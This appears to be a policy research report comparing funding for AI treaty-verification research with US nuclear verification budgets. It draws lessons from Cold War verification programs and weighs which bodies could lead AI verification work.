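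Tim Fist, a lead author of the institute's report, gave almost the same number in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He had no rigorous estimate, but he believed he had dealt with nearly everyone on the engineering side and put their number at "definitely less than 50". The interview may show where the figure of 50 came from, but it does not independently confirm it.

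Workshop attendance is a rougher check. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of roughly 40 people, including staff from think tanks and nonprofits, so not all of them were engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May workshop that drew more than 100 people, but that workshop took place alongside a computer security conference and covered many kinds of outside evidence about AI systems, so some attendees probably had only a passing interest in agreements between states. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers", which fits either headcount.

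The number of people working on AI verification depends heavily on the definition, as Lucid's staff shows. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company had 15 people in November. If Milton counted all of them as verification engineers, they would make up his entire worldwide total and leave nobody at Amodo. Unless Lucid hired most of them after August, Milton must have left out the staff who work on its commercial product, which proves to customers where an AI model runs. The middle count would include far more people. Fist says many thousands work on problems such as testing whether chips resist tampering and whether attackers can extract their secret keys.

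Even the higher estimate is small beside the rest of AI safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on non-technical work. Milton's 15 engineers would be 2.5% of the technical group, and the institute's 50 would be about 8%, even if all of them worked full time.

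### Checking the money

This section converts Milton's estimate to dollars at $1.34 to the pound, to compare it with American grants and budgets. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI. The rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave this as $161 million. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters story, used almost the same rate. At that rate, Milton's ceiling of £15 million is $20.1 million, and his lower range of £5–10 million is $6.7–13.4 million. The older rate of $1.25 would make the ceiling about $18.8 million and raise the ratios below by 7%.

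Milton's ceiling looks believable given the grant record, though it would leave little room for other spending if Longview Philanthropy awarded the most it expected to. Donors in the FlexHEG round expected to give $4.1 million, and Longview expected to award $2–10 million, for a total of $6.1–14.1 million. That leaves $6–14 million under the ceiling for all other spending, including smaller grants, money the companies raised themselves, the red team at Lucid's testbed and any staff time from AI developers.

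This check is only approximate, because both sums are planned awards and some of Longview's money may have funded work included in the middle count. The check may also miss government research. Fist mentions relevant DARPA programs but gives no amounts, and those programs may be general work on hardware security.

New money can also quickly exceed a total this small. Lucid closed a $13 million funding round on November 4, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is about 65% of Milton's ceiling for the whole field to date. Most of it probably belongs in the middle count, since the investors are paying for a commercial product, and Lucid will presumably spend it over several years.

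### The ratios

NNSA's Monitoring and Verification line received $102.8 million in fiscal 2026, five times Milton's upper estimate of total worldwide spending to date on AI verification. This comparison uses fiscal 2026 because it covers the date of Milton's estimate and is the latest year for which Congress has settled the budget.

Comparing one year of nuclear spending with all AI spending to date makes the gap look smaller than it is. A yearly figure for AI is fairer, but it depends on the period chosen. Amodo traces the field to 2020, and spreading $20.1 million over the six years or so since then gives about $3.2 million a year. But most of the recorded money is recent. The FlexHEG awards were due at the end of 2024, so it is more realistic to assume that all the spending fell in fiscal 2025 and 2026, which gives about $10 million a year.

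Staff costs suggest that $10 million is about right. The Institute for Progress allowed about $351,000 a person when it estimated the cost of a larger CAISI. At that rate, 15 engineers would cost $5.3 million a year and 50 people $17.6 million. Engineers in Sheffield, where Amodo is based, probably cost less, but they also need equipment.

The table shows how many times larger each nuclear total is than AI spending under the narrow count.

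| US nuclear total, 2026 enacted | All AI spending to date ($20.1m) | AI per year, if all since late 2024 ($10m) | AI per year, if spread since 2020 ($3.2m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and Verification ($102.8m) | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| The same plus Proliferation Detection and Nuclear Detonation Detection ($711.8m) | 35 | 71 | 222 |
| All of Nonproliferation and Arms Control plus all nonproliferation research ($1,020.8m) | 51 | 102 | 319 |

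All of these ratios use Milton's ceiling for AI spending. If the true total is £5 million, the ratios triple. AI spending would have to be about ten times his ceiling to bring the yearly ratio for Monitoring and Verification down to one.

**Broader counts of AI spending** narrow the gap. The middle count has no reliable total because chipmakers do not publish what they spend on security features. But about $93 million a year from them would bring AI spending level with Monitoring and Verification. Nvidia, AMD and Intel may well spend that much between them, since it is less than $5 for each of the roughly 20 million AI chips that Fist says exist.

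Under the wide count, the published budgets alone are enough to match Monitoring and Verification. UK AISI's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, and CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. With the $10 million from the narrow count, the total is $105 million. The extra £120 million for UK AISI would add $40 million a year if the government spread it over four years. Nvidia's pledge of computing time to British researchers would add as much as $50 million a year in kind.

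However, that compares a broad definition of AI verification with a narrow definition of nuclear verification. Most of the $105 million pays for testing AI models. The broadest nuclear total, $1,020.8 million, is a better comparison and is about ten times as large.

Leaving out nuclear operations can raise or lower the ratio. The Monitoring and Verification budget covers both operations and research without separating them. If half the money went to operations, the remaining $51 million would be about five times AI spending under the narrow count. But a comparison of research alone should arguably include Proliferation Detection, which is mostly research and received $300 million in 2026, an amount that alone is 30 times the AI figure.

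AI verification has almost no operating costs yet, but an agreement could create large ones. Fist estimates that inspectors would need to make around 10,000 visits a year to be 90% confident that the world's AI chips were where they should be. He puts the IAEA's current total at about 3,000 inspections a year. Remote location checks could replace some visits, but an AI agreement that relied on inspectors might still cost as much to run as the nuclear system.

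The fairest single comparison is between the $102.8 million a year for Monitoring and Verification and the $10 million a year for AI under the narrow count, a ratio of about ten to one. Both sums are mainly for checking agreements. Including operations makes the nuclear figure too high, while omitting long-term sensor research and the weapons budget's support for verification projects makes it too low. The nuclear figure also covers only one government, while Milton's AI estimate covers the world. A reasonable range is from five to one, if half of Monitoring and Verification is operations, to forty to one, if Proliferation Detection is included.

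### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear verification needs expensive equipment, including satellite instruments, while much AI verification uses software or small devices. Cankaya says engineers can build representative demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. This difference in equipment is a good reason to be wary of the ratios of 71 and 102, because both include satellite manufacturing. It matters less for the ratio of ten, because the satellite instruments have a separate budget line.

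AI verification will also get more expensive. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams, each with its own cluster of AI chips drawing less than one megawatt, would try to catch one another breaking mock agreements. A cluster near that limit would hold about 1,000 high-end chips, or 125 servers with eight chips each. Even at $200,000 a server, the cluster would cost $25 million, more than Milton's ceiling for the whole field.

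The objection about commercial spending is harder to answer. Chipmakers already pay for security features such as attestation, and Baker and colleagues note that some of these are common because they improve cybersecurity. A verifier could use them without paying for their development, so $10 million a year understates the resources behind AI verification, perhaps by a lot.

But the features now on sale leave most of the problem unsolved. Fist thinks they could support a workable system today, but that it would be "extremely brittle" against an owner who tampered with the chips. Baker and colleagues list several things that still need work, including secure clusters that both sides can guard, tamper-proof server enclosures, and ways to confirm from network traffic that a data center ran only the work it declared. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for any of these. Nuclear verification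 also benefits from work done for other purposes, since its researchers can draw on the weapons laboratories, so counting such help only for AI would bias the comparison.

Raw sums ignore the size of the activity that needs checking, and allowing for it makes AI verification look worse. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Dunya News. The $10 million a year spent worldwide on AI verification is less than 0.1% of that. By comparison, NNSA's 2027 request for Monitoring and Verification is about 0.4% of its request for weapons.

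Finally, nuclear verification is a mature program with established laboratories, while AI verification is a new field that could not use a similar budget. Dividing $102.8 million among Milton's 15 engineers would give each almost $7 million a year. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much AI verification should receive next year, but it does show how far AI verification funding is from the level the United States considers normal for keeping nuclear verification tools and experts ready.

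David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that because AI verification tools are not ready, a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Governments would then rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to reopen. The nuclear programs of the years around the 1963 test ban, when nuclear verification was also new, are a better guide than today's NNSA to how quickly money could produce those tools.

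## What the history of nuclear verification shows about money and speed

Amodo recommends two nuclear programs as models for AI verification researchers. Project Vela paid for the science of detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment let American and Soviet scientists measure explosions at each other's test sites. Milton adds a series of mock inspections that Britain held at its own secret sites around 1990. All three contributed to treaties. Two later projects, the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative, built devices for inspecting nuclear warheads, but no treaty has used the devices. Comparing the five gives some idea of when money speeds up verification and when something else limits it. Amounts in today's money are approximate and adjusted for consumer price inflation.

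### Project Vela

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests on October 31, 1958. American policy was to sign only if an effective control system could police the ban, according to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from about two years into the talks. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because a small one looks much like an earthquake from a distance.

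On September 2, 1959, the Department of Defense set up a research program, soon called Vela, in response to an expert panel's report. The money went to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which began by funding the US Air Force. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists the program's goals as detecting smaller explosions, finding reliable ways to identify them, and developing methods of on-site inspection, which meant locating an event accurately enough to know where to send inspectors.

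Before 1970, Vela's seismology cost $202 million, including large sums for building and running arrays of seismometers but excluding the satellites. That is about $2 billion in today's money, or $200 million a year. The AI field's estimated $10 million a year is a twentieth of that.

This funding changed seismology. Observatories had used different kinds of instruments, which made their recordings hard to compare. ARPA oversaw the development of the World Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which put identical instruments in dozens of countries. Seismologists could then map earthquakes more precisely and work out which way the rock had slipped. Their results became some of the best evidence for plate tectonics.

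Part of Vela found a use quickly. In August 1963, four years after the program began, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first two Vela satellites, built to spot such tests, went up that October. (DARPA's *Vela* puts the launch three days after the signing, which is too early.)

The 1963 treaty did not limit underground tests, so the seismology was not yet needed to verify compliance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but did not come into force until 1990. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 and is still not in force.

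It is hard to say how much of that delay better science could have prevented, since neither side based the number of inspections it proposed in 1963 on seismology. But negotiators wanted inspections largely because seismometers could not distinguish every small test from an earthquake. If Vela had started five years earlier, negotiators would have had fewer doubtful events to argue about.

Vela's funding also fell sharply well before the work was finished. ARPA's budget for seismic research dropped from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, or from about $260 million to $36 million in today's money. It recovered somewhat in the 1980s. From 1991 to 1996, a separate Air Force program funded university research on test monitoring through 57 grants or contracts. According to the National Research Council, the program had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not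 to take part. The unreliable funding put some of them off.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Verification also held up ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. An explosion's yield, the energy it releases, is difficult to estimate from another country. Some kinds of rock carry seismic waves better than others, so seismologists need explosions of known size at the same site to calibrate their estimates. The United States could not get this calibration data by installing more seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

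A change in Soviet policy removed the obstacle. *On-site inspections*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), dates greater Soviet acceptance of inspections to the "glasnost" (openness) of the mid-1980s and calls the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles a watershed. That year, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats with the test treaty, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In December, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to try out their methods on real explosions, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14.

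The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole near the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the crushed end, which shows how far the shock wave has traveled at each instant. In the same kind of rock, explosions of different sizes follow roughly the same curve, scaled by the cube root of the yield:

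R(t) = W^(1/3) · f(t / W^(1/3))

Here R is the distance the shock wave has traveled by time t, W is the yield, and f is a curve that depends on the rock. An explosion eight times as large sends its shock wave twice as far in twice the time. Analysts who know the rock can therefore work out the yield from the curve.

Both countries' teams brought their own equipment to both sites, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. A photo caption in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* describes US airmen tying down 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk.

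After the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted the Soviet Union to accept routine use of the method. But the comparison helped the two sides agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

The second explosion came only nine months after the summit. Published accounts do not give the cost, which must have been considerable for two nuclear explosions and a military airlift, but they do not suggest that a lack of money caused the long delay. The laboratories already had the instruments and the people, after decades of weapons testing and of ARPA's spending on seismology, but for 14 years they had lacked permission to use them at each other's test sites.

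### Britain's mock inspections

The British exercises tested procedures and needed little new technology. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, describes a two-year program of six practice inspections at government-owned sites, which the Ministry of Defence had recently completed with the Foreign Office. The inspections were meant to prepare for a treaty banning chemical weapons, not for nuclear disarmament, although some took place where Britain made or stored nuclear weapons.

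Under such a treaty, foreign inspectors might ask to search a nuclear bunker for chemical weapons. The host would have to show that there were none without revealing much about what the bunker did contain. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British negotiators, describes how the British learned to do this.

In the early exercises, the hosts granted access reluctantly and a little at a time. When inspectors finally got into a building, they sometimes found it empty, which made them more suspicious. The hosts then tried letting inspectors choose what to see. At an air force station, inspectors could pick any 20% of the storage bunkers. Staff covered the sensitive parts of the nuclear weapons inside while inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that designed and made weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about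 40 zones and let inspectors choose up to 20% of them.

Cooper thought this free choice practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons, which seems too optimistic. An inspector who picks eight of 40 zones has only a 20% chance of finding something hidden in a single zone, and about a 69% chance if the material is spread over five. The same kind of arithmetic applies to re-running a random sample of AI computations, but an AI verifier could draw thousands of samples.

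In July 1990 the UK government gave negotiators a 25-page report on the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention, which governments signed in 1993, lets any member that suspects another of a violation request an inspection of any site in that state, declared or not (Center for Nonproliferation Studies). By June 1999 Britain had received 28 routine inspections, 19 of them at current or former defence sites (Hansard, 1999).

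The parliamentary record gives no cost for the six exercises, but they probably took little beyond staff time. They went quickly because the Ministry of Defence ran its own sites and negotiators in Geneva were waiting for the results. The same government could order the exercises, grant access to the sites and use the findings.

### The information barrier

Warheads are harder to inspect than bunkers because the warhead itself is secret. In a 1967 US exercise called Field Test 34, teams of inspectors tried to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes as staff dismantled them. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that even the lowest level of access exposed many classified details, yet inspectors at that level were mostly guessing. They needed complete access to be reasonably sure.

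An information barrier is meant to avoid that trade-off. A closed device measures an object in detail, compares the measurements with values both sides have agreed on, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed or failed. The inspector learns whether the object has certain properties without seeing data that could reveal its design.

The best-known attempt to build one was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let the two countries place material from nuclear weapons under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, with no right to take it back. But the agency's ordinary measurements would have revealed secrets.

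Engineers got as far as a design for plutonium, which answered three questions.

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The device answers the first two questions by measuring gamma rays, because each isotope emits them at characteristic energies. To estimate the mass, it also counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons in small bursts, and the number that arrive together indicates how much of the isotope is present. If the mass of plutonium-240 is m and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is r, the total mass of plutonium is roughly m(1 + 1/r). For example, 100 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.1 would mean a total of about 1.1 kilograms.

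*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the prototype as a large box that showed a green light for yes and a red light for no. In secure mode, it shut down if anyone opened it.

Getting both sides to trust the inspection device was harder than the physics. The country being inspected had to be sure the device wouldn't leak secrets, and the IAEA had to be sure nobody had rigged it to give a passing result. If the IAEA supplied the device, the country would examine it by undisclosed methods, which could take 18 months, and might refuse to return it or explain why. The group thought it would be more workable for the countries to build several identical copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the rest until they were needed. AI verification researchers face a similar difficulty with network taps and with the servers that re-run computations.

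The Trilateral Initiative ended before the parties had settled this. The two countries also disagreed about what to submit for monitoring. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium warhead cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's approval to negotiate an agreement. New governments in both countries had other priorities and, in Shea's words, "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

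Mayhew blames timing, because political support ran out before the technical and legal work was complete. If so, faster engineering might have saved the project, and more money might have made the engineering somewhat faster. But finishing the box would not have settled whether to melt the cores. Mayhew adds that calling the project a feasibility study may have made it easier to fund, but also made it easy to abandon.

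Running costs do not seem to have been the main obstacle. One unofficial estimate put them at $10 million a year, perhaps $18 million in today's money, though the parties never agreed on an official figure. A separate 1997 US study estimated that it would cost $2.5–12 million, or roughly twice that in today's money, to prepare American weapons plants for inspections of warhead dismantlement and host the first inspection. The total cost of developing the box is not public.

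American and Russian laboratories continued the work without the IAEA and demonstrated the prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, when there was no agreement in which to use it.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 1998, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, began studying how to verify nuclear disarmament. It started working with Norway in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get them. The partners wanted to know whether a country like Norway could take part in warhead inspections without learning how to build a warhead.

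In June 2009, Britain and Norway tested two prototype information barriers at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2015) describes the device they went on to develop, which checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample was above an agreed threshold. In 2016 they put the designs, software and performance data online as a research tool that was not ready for real inspections.

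*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) calls the first three years rather tentative, because security rules and fear of breaking the treaty affected everything the partners did. During the same period, the British laboratory got much further with the United States. A 1958 agreement allowed the two countries to share nuclear secrets, and in 2011 they monitored the dismantling of a realistic mock warhead that contained real nuclear material. Access to secrets seems to have made a large difference, although the Americans also brought more money and decades of experience.

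Britain had little money for research on verifying arms control. The whole program received £2.2 million in 2010–11, or about $4.7 million in today's money, roughly half of what the AI field now spends on verification research in a year. Plant says the program's later budget of £2–3 million a year was less than 0.01% of spending on British nuclear weapons, but by his own figures it was about 0.06%, which is still very little. In 2017 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a two-week exercise at a former nuclear base. One senior Swedish participant said they had never learned more in two weeks. The exercise was meant to be repeatable, but Plant thought the British budget was probably too small for that.

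More money would have paid for more exercises and perhaps a better device, but it would not have created a treaty under which to use the device. Plant suspects that Britain cared more about diplomatic credit than technical progress for most of the program.

No treaty has used an information barrier, mainly because none has required anyone to prove that a particular object is a warhead. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have concentrated on missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. Inspectors under the 2010 New START treaty used fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that no radiation source was present. A 2002 treaty on cutting strategic weapons had no verification provisions.

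Another reason, according to Plant, is that nobody has worked out how to build equipment both sides trust. The two explanations may be connected, since negotiators have little reason to propose limits that nobody can check, and governments have little reason to pay for checks that no treaty requires. Mayhew calls this a Catch-22. A partnership of more than 25 countries later found that verifying dismantlement together is possible but will be challenging, according to NTI, a nonprofit that helps run it.

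### What set the pace

| Case | Funder | Performer | Duration | Cost in today's money | Treaty use | Main holdup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela | US Defense Department | Air Force, universities, companies | From 1959 | About $2bn on seismology before 1970 | 1963 for satellites, 1974 for seismology | Immature science, dispute over inspections |
| Joint Verification Experiment | US and Soviet governments | Weapons laboratories | 1987–88 | Not published | 1990 | Access to test sites |
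| UK mock inspections | UK government | Ministry of Defence, Foreign Office | About 1988–90 | Not published | 1993 | Little |
| Trilateral Initiative | US, Russia, IAEA | Weapons laboratories, IAEA | 1996–2002 | Development not published | None | Loss of political support, trust in equipment |
| UK–Norway Initiative | UK and Norway | UK weapons laboratory, Norwegian institutes | 2007–16 | Part of a UK program costing about $4–5m a year | None | Secrecy, lack of a treaty to serve |

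The outcomes of these programs match political demand more closely than funding. Negotiators were waiting for the results of the Joint Verification Experiment and the mock inspections, and each effort contributed to a treaty within about five years. The two warhead projects produced working prototypes, but no government was ready to use them when they were finished.

The strongest counterexample is the ban on underground tests. Negotiators were already discussing it in 1958, before Vela existed, and Vela was soon well funded. But in 1963 the three governments had to settle for a treaty that did not cover those tests. Political demand could not make up for immature science, and a few years of generous funding did not advance it fast enough. Vela is also the best evidence that large sums can matter, because without that funding later negotiators would have had far less seismology to draw on.

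An experiment in the Black Sea in July 1989 shows that a good result does not always need much money or a government customer. The United States argued that nobody could adequately verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The Soviet Union, which wanted such limits, invited five American scientists aboard the cruiser *Slava*. They came through a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. The team's leader said the US government had discouraged them from going.

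The Americans placed a detector about 70 centimeters from the center of a live warhead for about 20 minutes. The gamma rays showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet helicopter also detected the warhead's neutrons as it flew past, but those readings could not identify the type of warhead. Foreign scientists had never before taken radiation measurements of an operational warhead. The single close reading probably revealed no design secrets, according to Cliff and colleagues. But the experiment had no follow-up, and the two governments still kept the missiles that carried such warheads out of their main arms treaty, promising only to declare their numbers and stay below a limit.

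AI verification today is more like seismology in 1959 than the weapons laboratories' position in 1987. The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months because CORRTEX already existed. An AI agreement would need equipment that nobody has finished developing, such as secure servers for re-running computations, so money could make more of a difference now than it did in 1988.

Five cases cannot prove much, though. They overlap, since British and American weapons laboratories took part in several of them. They also come from a few governments that could afford the work and were willing to publish some of it, and failed or secret projects leave fewer records. Missing cost figures make it impossible to calculate what each project achieved per dollar. There is also no way to test whether the Trilateral Initiative would have finished in time with twice the money.

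### State property and private property

Governments owned almost everything these projects inspected, including the test sites, the warheads and the *Slava*. Once their leaders decided to admit foreigners, staff at the sites had to find a way to do it.

Private companies own most AI chips. To open a data center to foreign inspectors, a government would need either the owner's consent or a law requiring access. The owner would worry about model weights, trade secrets and customers' data, and might go to court. The nuclear lessons about access are therefore probably too optimistic for AI, at least in countries where companies can resist the government.

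The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent here, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. The bulletin that published Cooper's article also reports that Canada held a trial inspection at a Quebec plant owned by the drug company Merck Frosst, partly to see how inspections would affect confidential business information. AI companies would have the same concern, but a cloud company's data center also holds other companies' secrets, which a chemical plant usually does not.

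Private ownership can also make early research easier. A company can lend researchers a server without a diplomatic agreement, while American scientists needed the Soviet government's invitation to get near a Soviet warhead. A test involving two countries would be more complicated. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) expect that finding arrangements both countries accept will mean working with industry as well as public authorities. Two governments could settle the terms of an experiment between themselves in 1988, but at a commercial data center the owner and its customers would probably have to agree too.

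## Who should be responsible for AI verification research

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found that no organization had a mandate to make sure AI verification technologies could be deployed if governments needed them soon. Candidates for that role include an American consortium, a British team and a program shared with China.

### The July letter

The institute was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories argued that society might need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated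 AI development.

The request names no agency, sum or deadline and does not mention verification. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked for preparation for future coordination, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

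The vague wording probably helped collect signatures, but it left others to work out what the tools should do. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would move staff and computing power to safety research or to applying existing AI. That would be harder to verify than a complete halt, because the verifier would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work in the same data center. The institute warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

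### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, according to Fortune (2026). A company can pause without any verification technology, but its rivals have to trust that it has done so.

In late November, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. The limits could be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's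 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and offered to work on shared measures. According to Kaplan, Pachocki's plan would have each company individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

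Such a promise would be hard to check. An outsider with access to a model and a suitable set of text could measure the model's loss, but would also need to know that the company had no better model elsewhere. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

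Anthropic has gone further on checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, which he called the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will come from several organizations, report incidents, and monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November.

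The comparison with banks is generous to Anthropic, since a bank supervisor has legal powers and these evaluators are there at the company's invitation. That difference mattered when METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but a Chinese official would have to trust both an American company and the American evaluator it had let in.

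A White House accord signed in September has a similar weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have backed these statements with money, engineers or hardware for treaty verification. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body would need tools that somebody else had already built. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Chip Security Act is one of three bills Amodei wants passed. His backing for it may be his most direct support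 for verification hardware, but the act deals only with chip location, a small part of what an agreement would need.

### A consortium led by CAISI and industry

The most detailed proposal would give responsibility to an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI and industry would lead with help from philanthropists. The Institute for Progress wants the consortium to first decide what its members need to verify and when the tools must be ready. The consortium would then plan the technology, give grants to technical teams, and advise diplomats on which agreements they could realistically verify.

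The consortium would also ask AI and cloud companies to contribute hardware for testbeds that researchers could tamper with or break.

The institute suggests prizes for problems with a clear answer. The consortium would publish a problem and pay whoever solved it, without lending equipment or choosing contestants in advance. One prize might be for telling what a data center is doing from its power use and temperature, even when the operator disguises the work. Another might be for zero-knowledge proofs that take less computation. The ZPrize, an earlier series of industry-funded contests, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category.

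The institute proposes a larger contest in which teams with their own chips would each get a development budget and make mock agreements. The agreements might ban training AI models, or using them to answer questions about making viruses more dangerous. Teams could win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. Judges would first look for weaknesses that an attack on the equipment might not reveal, such as an employee vulnerable to blackmail. Lucid Computing and others are already developing this idea. The institute accepts that no contest would reproduce what a determined state could do.

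The last step would be a pilot data center that runs real AI work and lets others verify what it is running at an acceptable cost. US intelligence agencies would help look for ways to cheat it. The institute gives no price for the pilot or for the consortium as a whole, but it cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small proof-of-concept data center secure enough to protect model weights from hostile states. That is a different kind of facility, but if the pilot had a similar price, it would cost about twice Tom Milton's upper estimate of all spending on the field so far.

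The institute gives three reasons for involving the US government. Rival AI companies may not work closely together without it, officials know best which claims an international agreement would have to cover, and their presence would build confidence that the technology is viable. A 2010 law also lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions with private money, provided that donors get no special treatment.

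That last condition would be useful for the whole consortium, because companies that might face inspection would help decide what inspectors can check. They would have an incentive to choose claims that are easy to prove and don't involve their most valuable research. CAISI would be poorly placed to overrule them because its budget is small, it depends on voluntary cooperation, and the institute also wants CAISI to place staff inside the same companies and sign contracts with them.

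The institute concedes that American involvement could make other governments trust the technology less. It says several governments would ideally take part, or at least be able to watch, but it considers a quick start more important. That is reasonable for early prototypes, which will change many times. Leaving other governments out becomes riskier once engineers have settled the decisions a rival would most want to examine, such as who makes the secure processor and who holds its keys.

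### The same body without the government

Philanthropists could set up the consortium themselves without waiting for Congress, and they could hire engineers and publish designs without agency approval. A private body might also find it easier to invite Chinese researchers, although American donors already have difficulty paying for work in China.

A charity's main problem would be access. It can buy a rack of chips, but it cannot order Nvidia to explain its firmware, and a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. The charity would also have to guess what diplomats need. Negotiators in the test-ban talks needed the Defense Department's early nuclear research, while donors in 2026 have only a general request for tools, made in a letter.

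A charity would also struggle to test its devices against the best attackers, who work for governments. If an intelligence agency helped, it might forbid publishing the results, and the charity would lose some of the openness that made it attractive. The charity's independence from industry would depend on where its money came from, since much of the expected growth in AI philanthropy comes from AI company shares.

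### A team in UK AISI

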